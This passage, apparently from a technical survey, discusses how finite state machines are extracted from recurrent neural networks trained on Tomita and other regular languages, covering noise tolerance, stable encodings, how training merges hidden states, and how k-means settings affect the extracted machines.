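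Each round produces a machine whose states are the current regions. An arrow for a symbol runs from one region to another if the symbol takes at least one vector in the first region to a vector in the second, so a state may have several arrows for the same symbol. Blair and Pollack prove that if every state in some round has only one arrow per symbol, the procedure is finished and the machine matches the network on every string. In the proof, the machine starts in the region that contains the network's initial vector. Since there is only one arrow for the next symbol, it must lead to the region that contains the network's next vector. The same holds for each later symbol, so the machine ends in the region that contains the network's final vector. Each region is either wholly accepting or wholly rejecting, so the machine accepts the string exactly when the network does.

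In the one-unit network, each round adds at most one cut. An input of 0 takes h to h/2, and an input of 1 takes it to h/2 + 1/2, so the value that lands on an existing cut is the fractional part of twice that cut. Starting from 0.6, the procedure adds 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, then stops because the next value is 0.6 again. The four cuts make five regions, which are the states of the exact machine.

With an irrational threshold, such as 1 divided by the square root of 2, the procedure never stops. The cuts could repeat only if two different powers of 2 times the threshold differed by a whole number, which would make the threshold rational. Every cut separates values of h that the network classifies differently after some continuation, so the network has infinitely many states in Kolen's sense, and no finite machine matches it exactly. Finite machines can still approximate the network to any desired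 accuracy. With q equal bins, only one bin can contain the threshold, and the majority label is wrong on at most half of that bin, so the machine disagrees with the network on at most 1/(2q) of long random strings.

A computer stores h with a limited number of digits, so strictly speaking every network run on a computer is a finite machine. With 32-bit numbers, a single hidden unit could have about four billion states, which is too many to draw in a diagram.

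Blair and Pollack trained second-order networks with two hidden units on Tomita's original training strings, excluding the empty string. These networks have only 17 adjustable numbers, including the initial hidden vector, so the reachable part of the space can be mapped in detail. Blair and Pollack replaced the continuous space with a grid of points, first 200 by 200 and then 500 by 500, and ran the procedure on each grid, where it must end. If the network's language is regular, the largest machine should settle at one size as the grid becomes finer; otherwise it should keep growing.

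| Language and stage of training | States, 200 × 200 grid | States, 500 × 500 grid | States in the target machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 341 | 881 | 3 |
| 3 | 272 | 808 | 5 |
| 4, training strings just learned | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 |
| 4, after further training | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 21 | 7 | 4 |
| 6, training strings just learned | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 |
| 6, after further training | 3 | 3 | 3 |
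| 7 | 264 | 806 | 5 |

When the seven networks first classified all their training strings correctly, only those for languages 1 and 5 appeared to be regular. The networks for languages 4 and 6 became regular with more training, but those for languages 2, 3 and 7 had not after 10,000 epochs (passes through the training strings). For these three, the number of states in an extracted machine reflects the grid more than the network.

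By contrast, the seven-state machine extracted from the network for language 5 suggests that the network's language is regular. The procedure yields only minimal machines, so if seven is the right number of states, the network learned a regular language other than the intended one.

Blair and Pollack call the comparison of grids strong empirical evidence rather than proof, and they do not claim that it is efficient for larger networks. They attribute the result to Tomita's small training sets, because a network may fit a few strings more easily with a non-regular language than with the regular one a person would guess. They think fuller training sets might prevent this. Non-regular behaviour can also be the goal of training, since recurrent networks can learn to predict context-free and context-sensitive languages, as Wiles, Blair and Bodén describe in *Representation Beyond Finite States*.

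Some exact facts about a non-regular network can still be stated finitely. The early rounds for language 2 produced machines with several arrows per symbol. Blair and Pollack could tell from these machines that the network rejects every string ending in 1 or in 110, and accepts 10 repeated one or more times. These statements hold for strings of every length. They could be derived because the conflicting arrows were kept. A method that chose the most frequent arrow would have given a complete machine with no sign of which parts were reliable.

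### Networks that tolerate noise

A tiny disturbance can change the output of both Kolen's chaotic network and the one-unit network. The string 100110011001 brings h to 0.59985, so if the threshold is 0.6, an error of 0.0002 could turn a rejection into an acceptance. Other strings bring h even closer to the threshold.

Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, asked what follows if a network does not have this weakness. The theorem has these conditions:

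- The network has a finite number of hidden units.
- At every step, noise may move the hidden vector by any amount up to some fixed limit greater than zero.
- The network nevertheless gives the same output as a particular DFA on every string.

The network must therefore organise its hidden vectors to mimic the states of the minimal DFA. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, a text on discrete-time recurrent neural networks, states more exactly that each DFA state corresponds to a closed set of hidden vectors. These sets do not overlap, and each has a nonempty interior, meaning it contains at least a small ball.

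After any prefix, noise could have put the hidden vector anywhere within a small ball. If two vectors in that ball had different futures, some continuation would produce an error for one of them, which the third condition rules out. So all the vectors in the ball belong to the same state. The space of hidden vectors is bounded, so only a limited number of balls of the same size fit into it without overlapping, which limits the number of states. For a single unit with values between 0 and 1 and noise of up to 0.01, there is room for about 50 states.

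Networks that tolerate noise can therefore recognise only regular languages. Casey stated this as a corollary in 1996, but the proof needed a more general theorem than the one in the paper. Casey (1998), in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages*, stated that theorem and repaired the proof. Maass and Orponen, in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations*, proved that even arbitrarily small noise reduces the computing power of a wider class of systems to that of finite automata. If the networks for languages 2, 3 and 7 really recognise non-regular languages, then any amount of noise, however small, would change their answers on some strings.

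Casey's result also supports extraction by equal bins. The sets are closed and do not overlap, so a gap of some minimum width separates any two of them. Once the bins are smaller than this gap, no bin can touch two sets, and the binning method of Giles and colleagues finds the right machine. The theorem does not give the required number of bins in advance.

This guarantee fails without noise tolerance. Tiňo, Horne and colleagues show in *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* that if a network exactly reproduces a minimal finite machine, grouping its reachable hidden vectors by the behavior that follows from them recovers that machine. This result does not require noise, but it does not establish how far apart the groups are. In the one-unit network with a threshold of 0.6, the five groups touch, so none of the divisions into 8, 16 or 1,024 bins recovers them.

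The kind of noise matters too. Casey's noise has a strict upper limit, which makes it a fair model of computer rounding errors. Gaussian noise, which follows the bell curve, is usually small but can occasionally be any size. Maass and Sontag prove in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets* that a recurrent network with Gaussian noise cannot recognise even the language of strings that begin with 0. "Recognise" here means that on every string the probability of a correct answer exceeds one half by at least some fixed margin. Each step erases at least a fixed fraction of the difference between any two histories, so after enough symbols the first one has too little effect on the network to determine its answer reliably. Apart from a finite number of short strings, such a network can base its answer only on the last few symbols. The languages of machines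 A and B are of this kind, but none of Tomita's seven are.

Kolen showed that finite behaviour is an assumption, and Casey showed that noise tolerance is enough to justify it. Which result applies depends on the network. Watrous and Kuhn's oscillating network fails Casey's third condition even without noise, though the machine extracted from it was correct. Tiňo and colleagues describe the same pattern in general, with regions of hidden vectors that at first act as the states of the correct machine but degrade as one symbol repeats. A researcher can therefore extract a correct machine from a network that does poorly on long strings.

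### Networks with saturated units

Casey's theorem describes noise-tolerant networks but doesn't show how to get one. In *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Omlin and Giles (1996) build a network for any DFA and prove that it classifies strings of every length correctly. The network is second-order, with one hidden unit for each DFA state and one more to indicate whether the string is accepted. At any time, the unit for the current state should be close to 1 and the units for the other states close to 0. Units that stay near 0 or 1 are called saturated.

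Every weight is +H, −H or 0, where H is a strength the designer chooses, and every unit has a bias of −H/2. If the DFA moves from state j to state i on some symbol, the weight from unit j to unit i for that symbol is +H, which switches unit i on. Unless i and j are the same state, the weight from unit j to itself for that symbol is −H, which switches unit j off. The verdict unit receives +H if the new state is accepting and −H if it is rejecting.

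Because the units are continuous, they are never exactly on or off, and small errors could build up. If no other unit interferes, a signal of strength x becomes

s(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(H(1 − 2x)/2))

at the next step. When H is 4 or less, repeating this function brings every starting value to 0.5, and the network forgets its state. When H is above 4, there are two stable levels, and signals that start on either side of 0.5 move towards the level on their side. At H = 8 the levels are about 0.02 and 0.98. The network then corrects its own small errors at every step, which is the opposite of what happens in Kolen's example.

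In the full network, the units that should be off still leak small signals into the others. Omlin and Giles assume the worst case, in which a unit receives leaks from all n state units. Call the level at which the off signals then settle a, and the tipping point above which they would rise instead a₀. Call the level at which the on signals settle b, and the tipping point below which they would collapse b₀. The states remain stable for strings of any length if:

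- H is large enough for both stable levels to exist in the worst case;
- a < (1/n)(1/2 + a₀/H);
- b > 1/2 + a + b₀/H.

For the network to accept the same language as the DFA, the verdict unit must also give the correct output. A corollary guarantees this if H meets the first condition and b > (1/2)(1 + 1/n + 2b₀/H), assuming the off signals are below 1/(2n).

Omlin and Giles tested the construction on a random minimal DFA with 100 states, using 1,000 random strings of 1,000 symbols each. The network made many mistakes when the strength H was low, improved sharply between 5 and 6, and made none above 6.3. In an earlier version of the paper, their worst-case analysis gave 10.4 as enough to guarantee perfect classification of this DFA, well above what the test required. In *Stable Encoding of Large Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* (1996), they found that the strength needed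 was almost the same for random DFAs with 10, 100 and 1,000 states. It does grow with size for some extreme DFAs in which a great many states lead to the same state on the same symbol. *Stable Encoding of Finite-State Machines in Discrete-Time Recurrent Neural Nets* extends stable encoding to several common network designs and to any squashing function that is positive, bounded, continuous and always increasing.

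For a network like this, the extraction settings hardly matter. Cutting each unit's range anywhere in the gap between the off and on signals, such as at 0.5, puts every state in its own region. Omlin and Giles also prove a version in which the remaining weights take random values between −W and W, with W smaller than H and tighter conditions on the signals. Two such networks can differ in most of their weights and still accept the same language.

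The result shows that a continuous network can be a finite machine in the full sense of Kolen's definition, but not that training produces one. The earlier version of the paper states that it makes no claim about whether such a solution can be learned.

### How little two networks need to differ

A small change in weights during training can determine whether a network appears to have a finite description. After 371 epochs, Blair and Pollack's network for language 4 classified all its training strings correctly but did not appear to be regular, and on the finer grid the extraction procedure built machines with up to 2,564 states. One epoch later, the weights had moved by a distance of 0.004, and the procedure stopped after three rounds with the correct four-state machine.

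The same thing can happen between two training runs of the one-unit network. Suppose one seed produces a network that accepts when h is at least 0.5, and another produces one that accepts when h is above 0.49. The two networks agree on all 127 strings of up to six symbols, so training on those strings could not distinguish them. They first differ on 1111110, which brings h to 0.492, and they disagree on 1% of long random strings. The first network's minimal machine is A, which has two states. The second network's cuts start at 0.49 and take 22 different values before repeating, so its minimal machine has 23 states.

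Here the two networks differ, but only some extraction settings reveal the difference. With 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 equal bins, majority labelling gives machine A for both networks, so the two runs look consistent. With 64 bins, the first network still gives machine A, but the second gives a seven-state machine that accepts the strings that end in 1 or in 111110. This machine is also inexact, disagreeing with the second network on about 0.6% of long random strings.

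## How training decides which internal states merge

Omlin and Giles chose their network's weights to make it behave exactly like a given DFA. Van Rossem and Saxe studied how ordinary training can lead to such a network, using the parity task. Their network had one layer of 100 ReLU units (a ReLU leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into 0). They trained it for 1,000 epochs on every string of up to ten symbols. They started with weights at a tenth of a common default scale and used no regularisation (a penalty that favours simple solutions).

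### From a tree to a finite machine

Van Rossem and Saxe extracted a state machine at each epoch. They recorded the hidden vector after each training string and treated two vectors as the same state if the distance between them was less than 1% of the standard deviation of the hidden vectors.

At first the machine had few states, because small weights send most strings to nearly the same vector, and its outputs were random. It then grew into a complete tree, with a separate state for every training string. For strings of up to ten symbols, such a tree has 2,047 states. It gives the right output for every training string, but only by memorising the answers. An eleventh symbol leads to a new hidden vector that belongs to none of the existing states.

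The second phase began when the training error reached zero. States merged until every transition led to an existing state, so the machine became finite. The error on longer strings then dropped suddenly and simultaneously at all the lengths Van Rossem and Saxe tested, up to 10,000 symbols.

The merged vectors are very close together but need not be identical, and Kolen's example shows that close vectors can drift apart later. The network's accuracy on strings of 10,000 symbols suggests that these vectors did not. The average distance between hidden vectors never fell during training, so the mergers cannot be explained by the hidden space shrinking overall.

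### Why two histories merge

A network may answer correctly after reading one string and wrongly after reading another that requires the same answer. Its output changes continuously with its hidden vector, so moving the second string's vector towards the first's also moves the output towards the right answer. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest, can therefore pull the two vectors together, although the training objective does not reward having few states.

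Van Rossem and Saxe model this with two nearby hidden vectors that training can move freely. Each continuation in the training data has its own smooth map from hidden vector to output. Over a short distance each map is roughly linear, so the two histories' predictions differ by the distance between the vectors times a slope. If the targets agree after every continuation, training must bring this difference to zero, either by moving the vectors together or by reducing the slopes to zero.

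The starting values decide which happens. Let d be the distance between the vectors, s² the average squared slope over the N continuations that the histories share, and 1/τ_h and 1/τ_y the speeds at which training adjusts the hidden vectors and the output maps. It follows from the model's equations that this quantity stays constant during training:

A = d² − (Nτ_y/τ_h) · s²

If A is positive, the slopes reach zero first, so the vectors stay apart. If A is negative, the distance reaches zero first and the histories merge. For example, if d² starts at 4 and the slope term at 1, then A is 3, and the vectors stop moving when d² is 3. If the two starting values are swapped, A is −3 and the histories merge.

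When the targets differ after some continuation, the vectors can't merge, because the network needs a distance between them to give different outputs. The general formula for the final squared distance is

d² = A/2 + √(A²/4 + B²),

where B² is Nτ_y/τ_h times the average squared difference between the two histories' targets. The result is zero only if B is zero and A is negative.

To relate this to the settings of a training run, van Rossem and Saxe estimate the starting values from the initial weights. With small weights, each step of the untrained network shrinks distances, so d² starts out smaller for longer histories. A continuation also shrinks the effect of any difference on the output, which makes the slopes smaller. The requirement that A be negative then becomes roughly

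C < N · G^(n − m)

with these symbols:

- G is the scale of the initial weights, measured as the average factor by which one step shrinks distances. It is below 1.
- m is the length of the shorter history.
- n is the length of the shortest continuation in the training data.
- N is the number of continuations in the training data.
- C is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture.

Two histories therefore merge if their targets agree after every continuation in the data and this inequality holds. In the parity data n is 0, because each history is itself a training string, and the right side becomes N divided by G to the power m. Longer histories have fewer continuations, which lowers N, but when the weights are small, dividing by a higher power of G raises the right side by more. With G = 0.1, the right side is 255,000 for two histories of three symbols, which share 255 continuations,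 and 31 million for two histories of six symbols, which share only 31.

In the experiment, 103,460 pairs of hidden vectors merged, and every pair agreed on all possible future outputs. This is weaker support for the model than the large count makes it seem. In parity, two histories with the same current verdict also have the same verdict after every continuation. A network that fits its training strings can hardly give opposite verdicts from almost the same vector, so merged pairs would probably agree whatever caused them to merge. The pairs are also not independent, since 455 strings that share one state make 103,285 pairs. The effect of length is a better test. Agreeing pairs began to merge only once the shorter history reached a certain length, as the inequality requires.

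### Why the tree comes first

In the model so far, both vectors move symmetrically, so an agreeing pair only gets closer. This does not explain why the machine grows before it shrinks. Van Rossem and Saxe therefore built a second version in which the two vectors can move at different speeds. In its numerical solutions, an agreeing pair first moves apart, as one vector outpaces the other, and then merges.

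These differences in speed are expected when the strings differ in length. A long string passes through the recurrent weights more times than a short one, so the same change in those weights tends to move its hidden vector further. In the trained network, pairs with a larger difference in length more often moved apart before they merged. The later drop in the number of states came entirely from agreeing pairs that had first moved apart.

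### Where redundant states come from

Many pairs of strings with the same parity never merged. The 2,047 training strings form about 1.05 million such pairs, so if all 103,460 merged pairs came from this one network, about a tenth of them merged.

The inequality partly explains this. It is hardest to satisfy for short histories, so they tend to keep their own states even when longer ones merge. But some pairs above the minimum length also stayed apart. Van Rossem and Saxe suggest that these pairs never came close enough during training to interact. The machine can become finite even if these pairs never merge, as long as enough others do for every transition to lead to an existing state. This is why the final parity machine still had so many redundant states before minimisation.

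The extraction settings also affect the number of states extracted. In the model, the distance between two merging vectors decays exponentially but never reaches zero, so a smaller threshold delays detection of the merger, and a pair whose A is just below zero may still count as two states when training stops.

Redundant states are harmless, but a finite machine that fits all the training strings can still be wrong. Van Rossem and Saxe state that the learned and target machines must be equivalent if the training data contain all strings up to a length equal to the target's number of states. This condition is too weak. An 11-state machine that counts 1s modulo 11 and accepts when the remainder is odd agrees with parity on every string of up to ten symbols, but it rejects a string of eleven 1s, which parity accepts. If the training data contain only strings of up to ten symbols, only the string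 of ten 1s reaches the machine's last state, so no training string tests what happens when another 1 follows.

The guarantee holds if, in addition, all merged histories agree on every future output and every learned state contains at least one string shorter than the training limit. The training data then cover every transition.

### A sharp boundary between memorising and generalising

If the model is right, gradually shrinking the initial weights or enlarging the training set should eventually cause states to merge, because either change increases the right side of the inequality. Van Rossem and Saxe varied both. All their runs fitted the training data, and for each they counted the states at the end of training and measured accuracy on 30 strings of 100 symbols each.

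The runs fell into two groups, with an abrupt change between them. With large initial weights or too little data, the network kept a complete tree, and its accuracy on the long strings was 50%, or chance. With small enough initial weights and enough data, it formed a finite machine, and its accuracy was 100%. Since C is unknown, the inequality gives the direction of each effect but not where the boundary lies.

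Van Rossem and Saxe compare the boundary with the distinction between lazy and rich learning. A lazy network solves its task with its initial random features, and its weights change little, while a rich network reshapes its features to suit the task. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the same dependence on scale in other networks, where a larger output scale tends to produce lazy learning and a smaller one rich learning.

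A perfect score at length 100 is good evidence of generalisation, but it doesn't prove that a network has a finite machine. *RNN Generalization to Omega-Regular Languages* (2025) tests recurrent networks on languages of infinite strings. As the test strings grew beyond the training lengths, two of its networks were perfect at first, but their accuracy then fell sharply to 50%, starting at lengths of 345 and 300. Van Rossem and Saxe report no test that long for the boundary experiment.

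### What this implies for training seeds

Van Rossem and Saxe tested how weight scale and data affect the number of states and accuracy. They did not compare the machines that different seeds produce, though they remarked that different animals may learn different but equivalent versions of an algorithm. The predictions below are therefore inferences from their results.

The seed sets the initial weights, which determine the starting distance and slopes for every pair of histories. It also influences which vectors later come close to each other. If the weights are small enough and there is enough data, two seeds should therefore produce machines with different redundant states, and perhaps very different drawings. Both should minimise to the same two-state parity machine, so they would differ only in appearance.

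On the other side of the boundary, networks trained from different seeds have no finite machine in common. They agree on the training strings because they have memorised them, but training doesn't make them agree on longer strings. If two networks' errors on longer strings were independent, they would disagree on half of them. Clustering the hidden vectors with a fixed K would still produce a state machine for each network, and these machines could differ with the seed and with K. Close to the boundary, networks from some seeds might generalise while others do not.

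Experiments on other tasks suggest that richer learning does not always lead networks to one shared machine. Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 50 networks from different starting weights on each of four tasks from neuroscience, such as remembering the last signal on several channels. Richer learning made the networks' internal dynamics more alike, but it also made their errors vary more from one network to another when they had to work over longer periods than in training. If the networks had all learned the same machine, their errors should have varied less.

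Huang and colleagues suspect that the richer networks overfitted the training data. The parity network began to merge its states only once its training error had vanished, but they stopped training soon after the error reached a set level, so some of their networks may not have had time for a similar phase. Two of the four tasks, generating a sine wave and tracking a position, have continuous answers and so no small correct DFA, which makes the comparison with parity loose. Wider networks were more consistent in weights, dynamics and behaviour, as long as the strength of rich learning stayed the same.

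*Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) also reports that networks trained on the same task can reach qualitatively different solutions depending on their starting weights, although only a handful of mechanisms produced the variety of behaviour.

### Other tasks and architectures

Van Rossem and Saxe repeated their experiments on random DFAs with up to seven states. They built each DFA by giving every transition a 75% chance of leading to a new state and otherwise sending it to an existing one. These tasks can be a harder test of the agreement condition than parity, because two histories with the same current verdict may still need separate states. The results were consistently qualitatively similar, and in the example shown, the learned machine equals the one that defined the task. On parity, they also got similar results when they replaced the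 ReLU units with tanh units and when they added a sudden jump to the output function, though training was noisier with the jump.

The pattern did not carry over fully to transformers. Van Rossem and Saxe trained a one-layer transformer on subtraction modulo 96 and found no clear merging of its hidden vectors. However, the number of distinct patterns in its attention matrix, which sets how much each position draws on the others, rose and then fell. On modular addition, the number of attention patterns also rose and fell, but the number of hidden states kept growing. These counts are sensitive to the distance threshold, since a much larger or smaller one gave either a single state or the maximum number at every epoch. Even if a transformer's hidden vectors did merge, this would not produce a finite machine in the same way. Merged vectors in a recurrent network have the same successors because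 the network applies the same function after every symbol, but a transformer has no such function.

Van Rossem and Saxe state that their model covers only pairs of nearby vectors and leaves out effects across the whole hidden space, higher-order interactions, noise, regularisation and the biases of particular architectures. They add that a state machine may not fully describe a network that handles more complex or continuous data. They did check the linear approximation, and for pairs that merged, the linear term was on average at least ten times the size of the next term.

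Architecture can matter a great deal, even among recurrent networks. The model applies to any network whose recurrent function is smooth and flexible enough, but some recent designs restrict that function so that, for any given symbol, the new hidden vector is a linear function of the old one plus a constant. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*, prove that such networks cannot both preserve states and correct errors in the directions that separate them. They also find that, in practice, these networks learn solutions that work only for inputs up to a certain length.

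Howe (2026), in *The Automaton Underneath*, trained a network of this type on parity with strings of 32 symbols. For each symbol, the network reflects the hidden vector and then adds a vector that depends on the symbol. Neither operation changes the distance between two hidden vectors, so if two histories lead to slightly different vectors, reading the same symbols afterward can't bring them closer. Across five seeds, the network was perfect at length 32, but its median accuracy at length 512 was 50%. When Howe removed the added vector and trained again, the median at length 512 was 100%. Removing it from the original networks without retraining also restored accuracy at that length for all five seeds. Training had therefore produced reflections that track parity correctly, and the added vector had caused the errors on longer strings.

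## Experiments that change the clustering and the number of states

Even when training has gathered a network's hidden vectors into groups, a clustering method still has to find them, and a researcher using k-means must choose the number of clusters in advance. The target machine's number of states is a poor guide to this number because a network may keep many redundant states.

For each Tomita language, Wang and colleagues ran k-means on their ten second-order networks, each trained from a different random initial hidden vector. They tried every K from 3 to 15, for a total of 130 extractions per language. An extraction counted as a success if the minimised machine correctly classified every test string. The test strings had 3 to 15 symbols, and the networks themselves made no errors on them, so any failure came from the extraction.

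The success rate averaged 75% across the seven languages, ranging from 50% for language 3 to 100% for language 1. For all languages except 1 and 2, machines extracted with K below 8 had poor and widely varying accuracy. With larger K, accuracy rose and most of the variation disappeared.

At small K, Wang and colleagues could not tell whether K or the initial hidden vector mattered more. They also ran k-means only once per network at each K, so their results do not show how much a machine changes when only the clustering seed changes.

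### Why too few clusters give a wrong machine

Suppose a network for language 4 (no 000) has learned the target machine exactly, and its hidden vectors form four tight groups:

- strings that are empty or end in 1
- strings that end in a single 0
- strings that end in exactly two 0s
- strings that already contain 000, which the network rejects

With K = 3, k-means has to put at least two of these groups in one cluster, and the extracted machine depends on which groups it combines.

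If the clustering joins the "single 0" and "two 0s" groups, the new cluster seems to have two possible next states on the symbol 0: itself and the rejecting cluster. The extraction keeps only the more frequent transition, which is the one back to the same cluster, because a string must take it before it can take the other. The extracted machine then cannot reach the rejecting cluster, so it minimises to a single state that accepts every string.

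If k-means instead joins the "two 0s" group with the rejecting group, the extracted machine rejects every string that contains 00. On random strings of 15 symbols, the network visits the rejecting group about four times as often as the "two 0s" group, so the majority vote makes the joint cluster a rejecting state that no symbol leads out of. The two machines accept different languages even though they come from the same weights and the same K, and the only difference between the extractions may be where k-means placed its first centres.

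Wang and colleagues measured cluster quality with the silhouette coefficient, which compares each vector's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. Below K = 6, the clusters were much more poorly separated and the score varied more. At larger K, the score hardly changed. According to Wang and colleagues, this is because the large clusters already hold most of the vectors, and the additional clusters pick up outliers and become redundant states that minimisation later removes.

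*On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) gives the usual advice to set K generously high and then minimise the machine.

### Runs that could not succeed

Some runs were bound to fail because K was too small. The machine that Wang and colleagues extracted for language 3 has six states, because it also encodes the minimum string length. The runs with K of 3, 4 or 5, which make up 30 of the 130, could not produce it. Some values of K were also too small for languages 4 and 7.

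| Language | States in the extracted machine | Values of K that are too small | Runs affected | Highest possible success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3 to 5 | 30 of 130 | 77% |
| 4 | 5 | 3 and 4 | 20 of 130 | 85% |
| 7 | 7 | 3 to 6 | 40 of 130 | 69% |

These ceilings apply if success means finding the machine that Wang and colleagues show. Their test was slightly easier to pass because it contained no short strings. The ordinary five-state machine for language 3 would also have passed, and a run with K = 5 could in principle have found it.

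At least 35 of the 65 failed runs on language 3 had enough clusters, since at most 30 had K below 6. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor result to small values of K, but these explain less than half of the failures.

The 75% average also depends on the range of K. It would have been higher for the same networks and method if the range had started at 8 instead of 3.

### Network size and training time

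For language 3, networks with more hidden units reached perfect test accuracy sooner and gave the correct machine for more values of K. Most values worked for networks with more than 20 units, but only a limited range worked for smaller ones. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the groups of hidden vectors lie further apart in larger networks.

They also extracted machines from networks trained for different numbers of epochs, and tested both on 100,000 strings of 200 symbols.

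| Language | Epochs | Network accuracy, short strings | Network accuracy, 200 symbols | Machine accuracy, 200 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 99% | 9% | 100% |
| 3 | 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 30 | 99% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 40 | 100% | 1% | 100% |
| 5 | 750 | 44% | 45% | 67% |
| 5 | 800 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For language 3, extraction gave a perfect machine from a network that was wrong on most long strings. Wang and colleagues conclude that extracting a correct machine takes less effort than training a perfect network. This does not hold for language 5, where the machine became correct only once the network did. Language 7 is a clearer exception. After 40 epochs, the network was right on 99% of its training strings and 94% of the test strings, but the machine extracted from it was right on only 0.2%. Twenty epochs later, both were perfect on the test strings.

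The machine extracted from the language 4 network after 40 epochs is correct, but it is almost entirely wrong as a description of how the network treats long strings. Almost every random string of 200 symbols contains 000 and should be rejected. The network is right on only 1% of these strings, so it must be accepting nearly all of them. The machine rejects them, so its accuracy is perfect but its fidelity to the network on these strings is about 1%.

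Wang and colleagues report that even incorrect machines can outperform their networks on long strings. They trained two networks with nine hidden units on languages 3 and 4. Both networks classified every short test string correctly, while the machines extracted from them were 93% and 98% accurate. As the strings grew from 20 to 200 symbols, the networks made more errors and the machines made fewer. Wang and colleagues suggest that the machines improved because a growing share of the strings should be rejected, and the incorrect machines reject most of those. If so, the improvement comes from the change in the test strings and is not evidence that the machines describe the network or the language well.

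### Does retraining answer Kolen?

Wang and colleagues say their experiment addresses Kolen's concern about nearby hidden vectors drifting apart, because extraction was very insensitive to the hidden layer's initial conditions. But they use "initial conditions" in a different sense from Kolen.

Kolen's argument concerns two nearly equal hidden vectors in one network with fixed weights. Wang and colleagues changed the initial vector and then trained a new network. Training can adapt the weights to almost any initial vector, so their result shows that training works with different initial vectors. It does not show whether a small disturbance grows or dies out once the weights are fixed. Raising K does not test this either, since Kolen's argument applies to regions of any size.

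*Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) reports a direct test of what happens when a trained network's hidden vector is disturbed. The test started networks in one of their clusters, added Gaussian noise to the hidden vector and then fed in symbols. In the example for language 3, which had 1,000 trials, the activity returned to the expected clusters within a few steps. The test covered every cluster and every input string of five symbols, and by the end the spread had shrunk almost to zero.

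This is good evidence that nearby vectors did not diverge in those networks, at least over five symbols. The test could miss slower drift, since the network that Watrous and Kuhn described began to oscillate only after about 30 symbols.

Wang and colleagues' results bear indirectly on the question. If hidden vectors scattered widely within 15 symbols, many clusters would have conflicting next states, and extraction would rarely give a correct machine. However, keeping only the most frequent transition hides milder conflicts. Good behaviour up to 15 symbols also does not last in every network. In the network for language 4, the hidden vectors evidently left the rejecting region on long strings.

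### Other types of network

*A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) repeated the 130 extractions per language with five types of network: Elman, second-order, LSTM, GRU and multiplicative-integration. The last type multiplies the contributions of the input and the previous hidden vector entry by entry. The networks for a given language had roughly the same number of weights, and all networks reached 100% accuracy on their training strings.

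On the easier languages, every type of network gave more accurate and less variable machines as K increased. Second-order networks needed the smallest K, and their machines varied least. On languages 5 and 6, only the second-order and multiplicative-integration networks yielded any correct machines.

Accuracy and the success rate sometimes differed greatly. For Elman networks on language 2, which contains very few strings, the extracted machines averaged nearly 100% accuracy, but only about 10% of them were correct.

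Wang and colleagues again attribute the difficulty of languages 5 and 6 to the similarity between accepted and rejected strings. Another reason is the structure of the target machines. In both languages, each symbol sends different states to different states, so reading further symbols can never correct a machine that has entered the wrong state. In language 4, by contrast, reading a 1 sends all three accepting states to the same state, so any earlier confusion between them no longer matters. An extraction error of the same size should therefore reduce accuracy more in languages 5 and 6 than in language 4.

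Wang and colleagues were surprised that LSTMs and GRUs failed on language 5. They suggest that these networks' states may not form separate clusters, so distance-based methods such as k-means cannot find them, although the networks' gates can still distinguish them. A larger study, described below, found the opposite for GRUs.

An accurate network does not guarantee a faithful machine either. In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) gave four training strings the wrong label, trained each type of network on languages 3, 4 and 7, and extracted machines with K = 20. Fidelity was at least 99% for second-order networks and GRUs. For multiplicative-integration networks it was 98%, 69% and 40% on the three languages, although the networks themselves were at least 99% accurate. The clustering is the more likely cause of the low fidelity,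 since a network that classifies 99% of strings correctly has evidently not learned much from four bad labels. Fidelity also rose as K increased from 6 to 30, which fits this explanation. Wang and colleagues instead blame sensitivity to the wrong labels. Each figure comes from a single trial, so the ranking of network types is tentative.

### Clustering the hidden vectors of 1,350 networks

Muškardin and colleagues tested whether clusters correspond to states on a much larger scale. They used 59 languages: three of Tomita's, two others from the literature, and 54 from randomly generated DFAs and Moore machines. For each language, they trained LSTMs, GRUs and two kinds of Elman network in three sizes, with two networks of each type and size. They kept the 1,350 of the 1,416 networks that were at least 80% accurate, and collected about 10,000 different hidden vectors from each.

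They first tested whether the states can be separated, using logistic regression, which learns flat boundaries from vectors already labelled with the target machine's states. It separated the states perfectly in 91% of the networks, so in most networks the states lie in different places. But someone who extracts a machine from an unknown network doesn't have these labels and must rely on clustering.

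They compared four clustering methods. For k-means, they set K in relation to n, the number of states in the target machine. The other three look for places where the vectors are dense, and do not fix the number of clusters in advance:

- DBSCAN builds clusters from vectors that have enough neighbours within a chosen radius.
- OPTICS works in a similar way but depends less on the radius.
- Mean shift moves its centres towards the densest places nearby, and its bandwidth sets how far each centre looks.

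The table uses the weighted ambiguity introduced earlier, which is 0 when no cluster mixes target states and 1 when every cluster mixes all of them evenly.

| Method and setting | Average number of clusters | Average weighted ambiguity | Networks with zero ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means, K = n | 8.5 | 0.40 | 4% |
| k-means, K = 2n | 16 | 0.20 | 15% |
| k-means, K = 4n | 33 | 0.07 | 32% |
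| k-means, K = 6n | 50 | 0.03 | 47% |
| k-means, K = 8n | 67 | 0.02 | 58% |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.5 | 200 | 0.18 | 27% |
| DBSCAN, radius 1.5 | 99 | 0.05 | 47% |
| OPTICS | 156 | 0.13 | 1% |
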